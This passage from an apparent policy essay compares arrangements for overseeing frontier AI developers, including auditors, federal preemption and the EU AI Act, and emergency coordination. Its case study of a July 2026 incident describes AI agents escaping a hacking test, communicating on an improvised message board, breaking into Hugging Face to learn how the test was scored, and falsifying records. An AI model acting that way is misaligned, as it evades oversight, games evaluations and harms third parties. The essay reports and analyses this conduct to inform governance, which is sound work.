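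Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord does not say who is qualified to be an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. A company might, for example, hire the firm that helped design its safety controls, or ask an auditor to examine only a few minor risks and then advertise the favourable report. Desai's firm, Schellman, sells this kind of assessment and could gain from rules that kept out less qualified competitors, but the gaps she describes are real. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) similarly argues that, without a credible market, auditors who do not work properly will undercut those who do.

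The companies have few auditors to choose from. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some White House officials and AI executives think the existing evaluators are too close to the leading developers. METR says it takes no money from frontier developers, but it has personal ties to some of them. One of the lead investigators of the Hugging Face break-in is married to a man who later joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, though a METR spokesperson said the appointment came after the investigation had ended. An Anthropic employee also recently moved to METR.

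Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese developers review each other's models instead. A rival would have the expertise to find faults and a reason to look for them. But it might steal ideas or exaggerate the dangers, and two developers that expected to review each other again could agree to be lenient.

| Arrangement | Who picks the overseer | Who pays | Who can dismiss it |
|---|---|---|---|
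| Ball's licensed overseers | Developer, from a licensed list | Developer | Developer by switching; commission by revoking the licence |
| Hadfield's regulatory markets | Developer, from a licensed list | Mainly developers | Developer by switching; government by revoking the licence |
| White House watchdog plan | Government | Undecided | Unclear, but the SEC or Treasury would supervise it |
| Hassabis's watchdog | Government, by recognising one body | Industry | Unclear, but government would supervise it |
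| Standards board on the accounting model | Foundation, with a veto for regulators | Foundation | Foundation |
| Auditors under the accord | Developer | Developer | Developer |

### Assigning auditors instead

A government could instead assign an auditor to each developer. The FRONTIER Act, a proposed US law, also includes evaluator assignment. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a version of auditor assignment with industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required these plants to have private auditors measure their pollution, and the plants chose and paid the auditors. The auditors regularly reported readings just below the legal limit when the true readings were higher.

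For about half of the 473 plants in the experiment, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other technicians checked some of the measurements by repeating them, and in the second year the auditors earned more if their readings were accurate. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant had met the limit, and the plants they audited responded by polluting less.

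This is direct evidence that auditors can become more honest when the companies they audit no longer choose and pay them. But the researchers changed several things at once, so random assignment may account for only part of the improvement. Pollution audits are also easier to check than AI audits, because a technician can measure a chimney's smoke again and get a clear answer. AI has few measurements that simple, although a second team could repeat an auditor's tests or plant flaws in a model to see whether the auditor found them.

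Having officials assign auditors is also risky, because they could send a lenient auditor to a friendly company and a hostile one to a company that had criticised the government. A lottery would prevent most of this if officials could not manipulate the list of qualified auditors. But with so few experts, a lottery might pick someone who knew little about the model or had recently worked for its developer.

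Industries may resist losing the power to choose their overseers. In 2010, the US Senate voted 64 to 35 to have a public board assign credit rating agencies to certain new investments, so that banks could no longer pick the agency that promised the best rating. The final law instead required a study and left the decision to the SEC, which did not adopt the system.

A compromise would let developers choose their regular overseer but have the government assign a second one, by lottery, to re-examine some models. This would preserve some of the competition that Ball and Hadfield want. If a lax overseer approved ten models a year and the government had one in five re-examined at random, the chance that at least one of the ten would be re-examined is about 89%, so the overseer would find it hard to hide habitual carelessness. But if only one of the ten was dangerous, the chance of re-examining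 that one would be just 20%. The government would therefore need to assign a second overseer to every model that could cause a catastrophe.

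## Whether national rules should replace local ones

A national standard can stop developers from choosing a lenient state. Lawyers call it preemption when a higher level of government displaces the rules of a lower one. It takes two main forms. A uniform rule, often called a ceiling, displaces every local rule on the subject, including stricter ones. American food companies print the same nutrition label in all 50 states because federal law stops states from requiring a different one. A minimum, or floor, displaces only weaker rules. The federal minimum wage has been $7.25 an hour since 2009, but most states have set a higher one.

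The two forms differ most when the national standard turns out to be too weak. A floor lets a state add what is missing, while a ceiling makes everyone wait for the national government to change the standard.

### The case for one national rule

A developer trains one model and offers it everywhere, so each state that writes its own rules adds to the cost of the same product. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, treats this burden as the main drawback of leaving AI regulation to the states. The burden falls hardest on small companies. If complying with each of ten different state laws cost $2 million a year, the $20 million total would be 0.4% of revenue for a developer with $5 billion in annual revenue, but 40% for one with $50 million.

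How much a single national rule would save developers depends on how the state rules differ. If one state wants a report within 15 days and another within three, a developer can satisfy both by reporting within three. But it cannot comply with both if one state requires it to publish a test result and another forbids publication. The existing state laws on frontier AI differ mostly in how strict they are, as in the first example. Dunne (2026), in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, describes the laws of California, New York and Illinois as an apparently coordinated set with shared definitions and core duties. However, state legislatures introduced more than 1,200 bills on AI in 2025 and enacted almost 150, so developers have reason to fear that later laws will be less consistent.

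A state has little control over a laboratory in another state, even if an accident there could harm its own residents. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, make this argument in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. A state emergency office would also need the national government's classified knowledge of weapons and foreign spies to judge some of the worst risks.

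There is also a democratic argument for national rules. Dunne expects many developers to follow the strictest common standard wherever their customers live, as companies did with Europe's privacy law. California's legislature could then effectively set the rules for Texans, who can't vote in California.

A federal ceiling can still draw on what the states have learned. OpenAI has proposed "reverse federalism", in which Congress would write the best state rules into federal law and then preempt the states. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out a weakness in OpenAI's framework. A federal centre would have to evaluate each model before release, but it could not block the release, and the developer could go ahead if the centre missed its deadline. An understaffed centre would therefore check very little, and the states could no longer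 do the checks it missed.

### The case for a national minimum

States can try out different rules, as they have with their frontier AI laws. In 2024, California's governor vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, that bill would have required annual independent audits, incident reports within 72 hours, and penalties of up to 10% of the cost of a model's computing power for a first violation. California's later law, SB 53, dropped the audits, allowed 15 days for most reports and capped penalties at $1 million per violation. New York has since adopted the 72-hour deadline, and Illinois has required audits. Two of the rules California gave up will therefore be tested in other states, which a national ceiling in 2025 would have prevented.

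A floor also offers protection if the national overseer is weak or captured. American banking shows what can happen without one. In 2004, the federal supervisor of national banks declared them exempt from many state laws, including those against abusive mortgages. Some states had seen the danger in these loans before the federal government did, but they could no longer apply their rules to some of the largest lenders. After the financial crisis, Congress made it harder for the supervisor to override state law. Many of the worst loans came from lenders that were not national banks, so overriding state law was at most one of several causes.

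This protection depends on states choosing to set stricter rules than the national minimum. If every state with a large AI industry wanted to please that industry, letting states exceed the minimum would add nothing. But one strict state may be enough if it has so many customers that developers would rather obey its law than leave its market.

US car emissions law shows one possible compromise between the two forms. Since 1967, California has been able to ask the federal government for permission to set stricter standards than the rest of the country, and since 1977 other states have been able to copy them. Carmakers therefore face at most two standards rather than 50. But the national government can try to withdraw permission, as it did in 2025, when Congress and the president revoked several of California's permissions, including one for a plan to end sales of new petrol-only cars. California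 sued. A floor protects states more firmly if they don't need permission to go above it.

### What California and New York require

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Illinois's governor signed a third law, SB 315, in July 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that it passed almost unanimously despite President Trump's threats against states that regulate AI.

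New York's final RAISE Act closely follows California's SB 53 (Future of Privacy Forum, *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*). Both require large frontier developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and to report on new models. Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* (2026) identifies differences that still matter for a company complying with both.

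| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if the danger is imminent | 72 hours |
| Agency that receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | Office within the Department of Financial Services |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

If a developer discovered on a Monday that thieves had copied a model's weights, it would have to tell New York by Thursday but could wait another week and a half to tell California. Once it had written the report for New York, sending a copy to California would take little extra work. The developer could have more difficulty if the two agencies disagreed about what counts as a serious incident. Regulators can interpret identical words differently, as the two aviation authorities did with the Boeing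 747-400.

SB 53 can also reduce duplication without preemption. California's emergency office can recognise a federal reporting rule that is at least as strict as the state's, and a developer that follows the federal rule then satisfies the state one.

### The president's order

In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which calls for a "minimally burdensome national standard" (Washington Legal Foundation [WLF], 2026).

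An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, because it gives instructions to federal officials. This one told the Attorney General to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. It told the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered most burdensome, and it threatened to withhold some federal broadband money. It also asked for a draft bill for Congress that would leave certain state laws alone, including those on child safety.

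Some states yielded to federal pressure. MultiState's *Trump Administration Uses Federal Preemption to Block State AI Laws* reports that Tennessee's legislature gutted a frontier AI bill after the White House intervened, and that a Missouri bill met concerns that the state could lose $900 million in broadband funds. Dunne also says the order led Colorado, Utah and Texas to narrow their laws. But New York and Illinois completed their frontier laws after the president signed the order, and KPMG considered it unclear whether the administration would challenge those laws or California's.

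This kind of pressure is a poor substitute for a national rule. It can stop a state from acting while creating no federal duty, and it works best on states that need the money, whether or not their laws are good.

### The FRONTIER Act

In June 2026, Obernolte and Trahan released a broad draft, the Great American AI Act, to provide the missing federal duties. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes its main concession to industry, a three-year ban on state rules about how companies develop AI. Sacha Haworth, who runs a group critical of large technology companies, told the Washington Examiner that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling" (*The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*).

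Seven weeks later they introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, with two more sponsors from each party. It would preempt state rules for developers only on disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits of how developers handle that risk, and incident reports. States could still enforce general laws, protect children, regulate how businesses use AI, and set conditions for their own purchases. The consumer group Public Knowledge supported the bill because its ban was narrower, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan.

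The three subjects are the core of the existing frontier laws. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois statutes as the clause's targets. The ban also no longer has a time limit. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects to this and to the lack of any way for whistleblowers to report violations.

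In exchange, the federal duties would go further than California's in some respects. A developer with $100 million in revenue and $2 billion in AI spending over three years would have to publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit. California's SB 53 doesn't require a framework from a developer that small, or an audit from any developer. The largest developers would also have to hire a licensed private overseer to judge whether their safety measures were good enough, not just whether they had kept their own promises.

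However, the bill could cover fewer developers over time. A new under secretary in the Commerce Department could raise the threshold of 10^26 training operations but not lower it. If better methods let a company train an equally dangerous model with half as many operations, the federal duties would not apply to that model. It is unclear whether a state could then regulate it, and a court would have to decide. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a risk from models above the threshold, which suggests that states could regulate models below it, but the preemption clause refers to any "AI model".

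State attorneys general would keep a role, since they could ask to receive developers' reports and sue for penalties of up to $1 million a day for each violation. Trahan's office said a similar feature of the June draft would let several enforcers apply one standard, so that the federal government would not be a single point of failure.

State enforcement would be a limited backup. If the US Attorney General sued first, a state could not sue the same developer over the same violation while that case was open. If the state sued first, a federal suit would pause the state's case. An Attorney General who wanted to protect a developer could therefore file a weak suit and settle it cheaply. The state could resume its case if a court dismissed the federal one without deciding it, but perhaps not after a binding settlement. States also could not make up for a weak federal rule by writing a better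 one.

The bill might also force California to stop enforcing its law months before the federal duties began. Large developers would have a year after the bill became law to publish their frameworks, and the under secretary would have 180 days to write the rules for those frameworks, but the preemption clause contains no similar delay. In a press release from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, one supporter of the bill warned against displacing state laws before the federal replacements were ready.

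The federal rules might also arrive late or not at all. The June draft would have given an existing federal centre $100 million a year, up from about $15 million, and special powers to hire experts. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an online commentary, found that the July bill gave its new office no budget or hiring powers. *Congress moves at tech pace*, another commentary, raises the possibility of courts striking down the federal duties but leaving the preemption in place, which would leave developers with neither set of rules to follow.

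Congress could prevent most of these gaps by making preemption conditional. State laws would stay in force until the federal office had written its rules and had the staff to apply them, and would take effect again if the office lost its funding or a court blocked the rules. Americans for Responsible Innovation supports narrow preemption with conditions. The Institute for Law & AI favours a narrower ban on state rules combined with stronger federal powers.

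Trahan published revisions on 19 November that respond to part of this criticism. They propose an Office of AI Security and would have the government assign evaluators to developers, whereas the July bill would have let each developer choose an evaluator from the licensed list. Under the revisions, a captured office could both weaken the rules and choose who applied them, which makes the states' power to set stricter rules more valuable.

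### Other plans in Congress

On the same day, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline for a bill that takes the opposite approach to preemption. The SAFE AI Act would require safety frameworks and incident reports from frontier developers, with civil penalties and emergency powers to stop a dangerous model. Jacobs calls the plan "a floor – not a ceiling" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Maloy, a Republican from Utah, also wants to let her state set its own safeguards, so the disagreement over preemption doesn't simply follow party lines.

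The outline is easier to support than a finished bill because its sponsors have not yet had to settle the details. A developer would still face several sets of rules, and Congress would have to define when a state rule is stricter than the federal one and when it is merely different. A shorter deadline is clearly stricter, but requiring another type of test might improve safety or just add work.

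*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft, considered by Senate negotiators, that would make AI companies legally responsible for taking reasonable care, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. Overriding state laws is easier to defend when the national overseer has real power, but a mistake or an abuse by that overseer would also have greater consequences.

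Senators are arguing over whether to create a new committee for AI. Several committees can now claim part of the subject, and even the narrower FRONTIER Act went to two House committees (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). A single committee could build expertise and make it clear which senators were responsible for watching the federal overseer, but it could also become too close to the industry. From 1946 to 1977, a joint House-Senate committee had almost complete control of nuclear legislation. Its members became strong promoters of nuclear power, and Congress abolished it and divided its work among other committees. A new AI committee would be less risky if the existing ones kept the right to hold hearings and demand documents.

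Both House proposals will expire if they have not passed by 3 January 2027, when the current Congress ends. Members of the next Congress would then have to reintroduce them.

### How the European Union divides the work

The European Union's AI Act applies directly in every member state and generally prevents national governments from adding their own requirements on the same subjects. The EU divides supervision according to what a company makes.

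The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models. Those that pose "systemic risk" have the heaviest duties, and the Act presumes this risk for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. National authorities supervise most finished AI systems, including those that sort job applications or assess borrowers. If a German company builds hiring software on an American model, the AI Office supervises the model and a German authority supervises the software. If the American developer sells its own hiring software built on that model, the AI Office can supervise both.

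The duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, get access to a model to evaluate it, and require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $5 billion in revenue, the maximum fine is $150 million, while California can seek at most $1 million for a single violation.

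In November 2025, the Commission proposed centralising more of the work through a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. The AI Office would become solely responsible for most systems that a developer builds on its own general-purpose model, and for AI systems built into very large online platforms and search engines. This would avoid 27 separate investigations of the same product, but if the AI Office missed a problem, no national authority would be responsible for finding it.

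National authorities have been slow to start work. The Act required every country to designate at least two kinds of authority by 2 August 2025, one to oversee the bodies that certify AI systems and another to check the systems on sale. Few countries had designated both by early 2025, and many missed the deadline. A designated authority still needs staff, a budget and powers under national law before it can investigate anyone, so a count of designated authorities overstates how many are working. Delay in one country can affect the others, because companies can sell the same systems throughout the EU.

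### One developer under both systems

Suppose a Californian developer with $6 billion in yearly revenue offers a frontier model in all 50 states and throughout the EU. Once New York's law takes effect, the developer will answer to six state bodies: a lead agency and an attorney general in each of the three states with frontier laws. It will also need at least one outside auditor because of Illinois's law, and it has already promised to hire one if it signed the White House accord. In the EU, one public body, the AI Office, supervises the model for all 27 countries.

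| Task | United States, under the state laws | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Receive reports of serious incidents | Three state agencies | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate |
| Check the developer's safety practices | Private auditor, in Illinois | AI Office |
| Demand access to test the model | Not a duty of the state agencies | AI Office |
| Seek or impose penalties | Three attorneys general | Commission |

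Both counts leave out the bodies that enforce general laws, such as privacy regulators, and the authorities that supervise the developer's customers. If a French hospital used the model to help diagnose patients, a French authority could become involved, and the developer would have to give the hospital's software supplier enough information to follow the law.

The clearest duplication is in the American incident reports. If thieves stole the model's weights, the developer could send much the same account to three state agencies. Each agency might notice different things in it, but none would have independent evidence. The developer does extra paperwork, yet the public gets less protection than one might expect from six bodies, because no state agency is responsible for testing the model before its release.

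In the EU, the AI Office can test a frontier model, but there is no backup body with the same power. A panel of independent scientists can warn the office about a model but cannot act if the office ignores the warning. The EU's AI Act largely excludes research and testing before a company puts a model on the market, so it may not cover accidents during development. California covers part of this gap by requiring large developers to report on catastrophic risks from models they use internally.

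Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, a developer would answer to the Commerce Department, the US Attorney General, a compliance auditor and a licensed private overseer, plus every state attorney general who chose to take part. Making rules uniform is therefore separate from reducing the number of enforcers, and a single overseer can enforce rules that vary by place.

It is too early to tell which system makes AI safer. California's law is 11 months old, the Commission has had its enforcement powers for four months, and New York's law has not taken effect. Catastrophes are rare enough that a few years without one under either system would prove little. More time will not fully solve the problem, because the same few developers have to follow both sets of rules. If the AI Office persuaded a company to improve its safety tests, the company would probably use the better tests on the models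 it sold in America too, and California's law would look more effective than it was.

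## Whether divided bodies can act together in an emergency

Most rules for AI developers apply before a release or after an accident. During an accident, somebody has to notice the problem, tell those who need to know, agree with them on what is happening, and order a halt. Having several overseers makes it easier to notice the problem but can make the other steps harder.

Suppose three overseers each independently have a 50% chance of noticing a runaway model within a day. The chance that at least one notices is 87.5%. If all three must then agree to a halt, and each independently has a 50% chance of deciding in time, the chance of a prompt halt is only 12.5%. Divided bodies therefore need a rule that lets any one of them order a short halt. The rule would cause some needless halts, but pausing a test for a few days usually does far less harm than keeping a safe model off the market.

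Dividing governance among several bodies can hinder every step of an emergency response. If each body thinks monitoring is another's duty, none may do it. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) points out that the cloud companies best placed to see an escaped agent's activity are not the organisations now monitoring AI for safety risks. A body that notices something may keep quiet because the information is classified, commercially sensitive or evidence in a court case. Bodies that share what they know may still disagree about what is happening, since the police might see an attack by unknown criminals where an AI regulator sees a test gone wrong. One agency might order the developer to wipe its computers while another orders it to preserve them as evidence, or each might wait for the other to act.

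### The break-in at Hugging Face

The best-documented AI emergency so far is the July 2026 break-in, in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test of their hacking skills and attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's August technical report lets readers work out when people learned most of what they knew.

In late May, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using an improvised message board and saw agents reaching the internet, neither of which OpenAI had allowed. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to a hacking test and saw that the agents were using a message board, but those on call advised that the test did not need to stop.

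On 4 July, the agents' activity took down a software service that they shared. Staff found that agents had taken control of the service. The staff rebuilt it, told its manufacturer about the flaw the agents had used, and restarted the hacking tests on 7 July. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders handling the outage did not know about the message board or understand its significance.

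The agents were back on the internet by 8 July and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face detected the intrusion that week. On 16 July it announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it and that it had reported the attack to law enforcement (The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). Hugging Face did not know whose model was responsible.

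OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July, another alert led OpenAI's staff to begin stopping the tests. By then, agents had also begun taking over part of OpenAI's cloud systems. On 20 July, investigators found Hugging Face passwords and access keys among the agents' files and told Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of them because an attacker had stolen them. Hugging Face had also found an OpenAI computer's name in its records. On 21 July, OpenAI announced that it was responsible.

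No overseer had a part in any of this. On 31 July a European Commission official said that OpenAI and Anthropic had each told the Commission about their incidents before making them public (unsigned article, *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*). The Commission's enforcement powers began two days later. By 9 October it had asked both companies for information (dpa-AFX, 2026, *KI-Angriffe*). The AI Office had found their voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of a Euronews story (2026, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic*). On 6 December the Commission was still assessing the replies, and a formal investigation could begin that month or in January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

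American officials used ordinary legal tools. Fifteen states told OpenAI to preserve its documents, and a few weeks later Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) began an investigation over the summer. In October, CBS News reported that the FTC had confirmed subpoenaing OpenAI and Anthropic. California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The Los Angeles Times reported that the state called the attack a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

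### What caused the delays

One way to tell whether division caused a delay is to ask whether a single body with the same powers would have been just as slow.

| Period | Length | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI staff see internet access (late May) to OpenAI stopping the tests (19 July) | About eight weeks | Poor communication and a misjudged alert within one company |
| Hugging Face's announcement (16 July) to OpenAI finding the link (20 July) | Four days | Two companies held separate evidence |
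| OpenAI's announcement (21 July) to the start of the Commission's powers (2 August) | 12 days | Missing powers |
| Start of those powers to the Commission's requests for information (by 9 October) | About two months | Probably ordinary legal process |
| OpenAI's announcement to California's lawsuit (16 November) | Almost four months | Ordinary legal process |

The longest delay before the tests stopped was inside OpenAI, which has a single chain of command. In July, one team's knowledge did not reach the leaders who needed it. The mistake in June was different, because the staff who investigated the alert knew about the message board but let the test continue. Merging every government overseer into one would have fixed neither problem.

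Division between the two companies accounts for four days of delay. The attack on Hugging Face had already ended, so the delay did not prolong it. But agents spent part of that time working their way into OpenAI's own systems. If the companies had compared evidence when they spoke on 17 July, OpenAI might have stopped the tests two days earlier.

The official responses are poor evidence against divided oversight. Europe's system for overseeing frontier models is more centralised than America's, yet the European Commission had not opened a formal investigation more than four months after the break-in became public. Several American states had acted by then. But none of their measures was meant to stop an attack in progress, so the states' speed is weak evidence of how they would handle one.

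Gaps in the law mattered more. The EU's duty to report serious incidents may not cover the model mainly responsible for the break-in, because it was an internal model that OpenAI never intended to release. The duty may have covered the role of a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale. Lawyers also disagree about how far the EU AI Act's research exemption protects the companies. In California, SB 53 requires reports when a loss of control causes death or injury, and in some cases when a model deceives its developer. It is therefore unclear whether OpenAI had to report a break-in that hurt nobody. Even if OpenAI had called California's emergency office on 27 June, the office would have had no power under SB 53 to stop the test.

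OpenAI has since changed its rules. It aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of its monitors finding something worrying. If the staff cannot show within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also working on a way to stop tests automatically when nobody responds to an alert. Under these rules, the staff on call in June would probably have had to pause the test. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face, but this is the company's own judgement of how a new system would have handled a known attack.

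Governments could adopt the same default. An overseer that received a warning would order a short pause, without needing to consult the other overseers first, unless the developer could quickly explain the warning away.

### Whether several investigators found more than one

The two companies learned more together than either could have alone. Hugging Face could see what the attacker had done but not who had sent it. OpenAI could see suspicious activity by its agents but did not at first connect it to Hugging Face.

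OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, to study the agents' behaviour. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI between 29 July and 16 August. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) drew on more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 records of individual agents' work. It found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the main message board and about 700 had joined the attack.

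The investigators also came to a different view of the agents' motive. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said that the agents had broken in to obtain the test's solutions. METR found that within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the answers. It concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored, because they wrongly believed that the scorer would reject answers obtained by cheating. The difference matters for prevention because hiding the solutions better would not have removed this motive. OpenAI's August report was closer to METR's account. METR's work informed that report, but OpenAI was also still investigating, so it is hard to say how much of the change was due to METR.

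METR reported that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the records it evaluated. This makes a second set of records kept by another organisation more valuable. METR had too much material to read and relied heavily on AI agents that it described as often unreliable.

This investigation's independence had limits. OpenAI chose the period that METR could study, from 26 June to 13 July, and could redact anything that was not public. METR took no fee but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. It acknowledged that it had considered how its report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions. But OpenAI twice invited the researchers back and gave them more data after they raised questions about what they had seen.

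METR's scope also left out the failures most relevant to emergencies: the warnings in May, the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems and the company's response. The public therefore depends mostly on OpenAI's account of why staff did not stop the tests earlier. Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026) reported in September that agents had hijacked Hugging Face users' accounts and looked for flaws in the site as early as May. In its report, OpenAI describes agents using exposed accounts in May but says it has no evidence of a connection with the July attack.

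The FTC and the states could fill some of this gap because they can demand documents without an invitation. They are slower than METR and probably have less technical expertise. California has yet to prove the allegations in its complaint, so it is not yet clear whether these investigations will find anything new. According to The Decoder, METR has acknowledged that a full technical investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months, and suggested that narrower early investigations could give other people the basic facts sooner.

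### Northern Rock

Britain had a more direct test of divided oversight in 2007. Northern Rock, a large mortgage lender, relied on borrowing from financial markets, and in August those markets froze. Three authorities shared responsibility under a written agreement. The Financial Services Authority (FSA) supervised individual banks, the Bank of England protected the stability of the financial system and could make emergency loans, and the Treasury was responsible for legislation and public money.

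Northern Rock warned the FSA on 13 August, and the FSA told the other two authorities the next day. The three authorities then had a month to prepare. They hoped that another bank would buy Northern Rock, but the most serious buyer wanted a large loan from the Bank of England and did not get it. On the evening of 13 September, the BBC reported that Northern Rock had asked for emergency support. Customers queued to withdraw their savings the next morning, in the first run on a British bank since the nineteenth century. The run ended only after the government promised on 17 September to guarantee the bank's deposits.

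In its January 2008 report, *The run on the Rock*, the House of Commons Treasury Committee placed most of the blame on Northern Rock's directors and found that the FSA had failed to supervise the bank properly. It also rejected the view that the three authorities had worked well together. They had known about the danger for weeks but had failed to prepare a deposit guarantee in advance.

Division was only part of the problem. The FSA did its own job of supervision poorly. Britain also had no special legal procedure for taking over a failing bank. Deposit insurance covered only the first £2,000 of a customer's savings in full and 90% of the next £33,000, so many customers had good reason to queue. The governor of the Bank of England told the committee that he would have preferred to lend to Northern Rock in secret but believed that European rules on market disclosure prevented it. A single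 authority would have faced the same legal obstacles, but it might have prepared the guarantee sooner because nobody in it could have assumed that the task belonged to another body.

The committee wanted a new deputy governor of the Bank of England to take charge of financial stability and failing banks, but it did not recommend merging the three authorities. Parliament went further after the much larger banking crisis of 2008. The Banking Act 2009 created permanent powers to deal with failing banks, and a later law abolished the FSA in 2013. The Bank of England took over supervising banks' financial soundness, and a new body became responsible for regulating how financial firms treat customers.

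Britain still divides financial regulation among several bodies, but the law is now clearer about emergencies. The Bank of England must tell the Treasury when a failing firm may put public money at risk, and the Treasury can then direct the Bank to use some of its powers. AI overseers could have similar duties without merging. For example, the law could require whichever overseer first learns that a model has escaped to tell the others within an hour, and it could name the official who makes the decision when they disagree.

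### A register of planned responses

In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2026), Isaak Mengesha, a researcher at the University of Amsterdam, proposes a way for separate bodies to prepare for emergencies without a common authority over them. Mengesha argues that developers' safety policies concentrate on preventing accidents and leave the response to improvisation. Preparing a joint response benefits everyone, but each organisation has to pay for its own part, so all of them do too little.

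Uncertainty about how other organisations will respond gives each one less reason to do its share. Mengesha cites experiments in which players could prevent a disaster by contributing enough money together. Cooperation collapsed when they did not know how much was enough.

He therefore proposes a Scenario Response Registry, run by a public authority. An independent panel with changing members would describe a set of possible emergencies. Frontier developers, cloud companies, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would each file a plan for every emergency that concerned them. Each plan would specify what would trigger action, what the organisation would do and what resources it had set aside. The registry would compare the plans, point out gaps and overlaps, and suggest changes. The panel would use exercises and real incidents to decide which emergencies to add.

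Based on the events of July, one emergency to plan for might be an AI agent that reaches the internet from a closed test. OpenAI could plan to stop the test within an hour and tell the registry. Hugging Face could plan to send every frontier developer a list of the stolen passwords after an attack by an unknown AI agent. The registry might then notice that OpenAI had not named anyone to receive such a list. If OpenAI had then named someone, it could have recognised the passwords as soon as it searched its agents' files, instead of first asking about its data as a customer.

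Mengesha suggests that governments could encourage organisations to file good plans by regulating them more lightly, giving them access to public computing power or letting them compete for government contracts. Organisations might also put up a bond, a sum of money that they would lose if they failed to act when their own trigger was met. A bond makes a promise more believable, but it also gives a company a reason to choose a trigger that is hard to meet, or to deny that an incident has met it. Somebody else would have to judge whether the trigger had been met, and would need access to the company's records.

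Mengesha describes several ways the registry could fail. The panel might leave out the emergency that happens, or include so many that nobody can prepare for them. Companies might file impressive plans that they lack the staff or the will to carry out. Industry could press the panel to ignore inconvenient dangers, and officials could press it to expand their powers. People might also feel safe just because the plans exist. Northern Rock is a warning, since the three British authorities had a written agreement about their roles but no guarantee ready to announce.

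Exercises would be the best protection against empty plans. If the registry staged a mock escape on a Saturday night and nobody at a developer answered the phone, it would learn more than it could from reading the developer's plan. Mengesha thinks a basic registry would need only a set of emergencies, some willing participants, a body to review the plans and regular exercises. A few countries or companies could start one and later connect it to others if their procedures were compatible.

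Bollinger and colleagues address how to detect an emergency, the step before responding to it. They propose an international network, independent of frontier developers and of any one government, to look for signs of AI systems outside human control. In the July incident, the agents were using services run by at least two other companies by 9 July, two days before they broke into Hugging Face. A network that collected reports from such services might have noticed a pattern, but only if the companies had recognised the activity as unusual. Bollinger and colleagues accept that the most revealing information, such as records of what a model is doing, usually belongs to private companies. The network would therefore need agreements to share data.

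### The cost of sharing secrets

Sharing information helps bodies act together, but it also gives thieves more places to steal it from. Mengesha would share the list of emergencies widely but restrict the plans, because an attacker could learn from a detailed plan which responses to expect.

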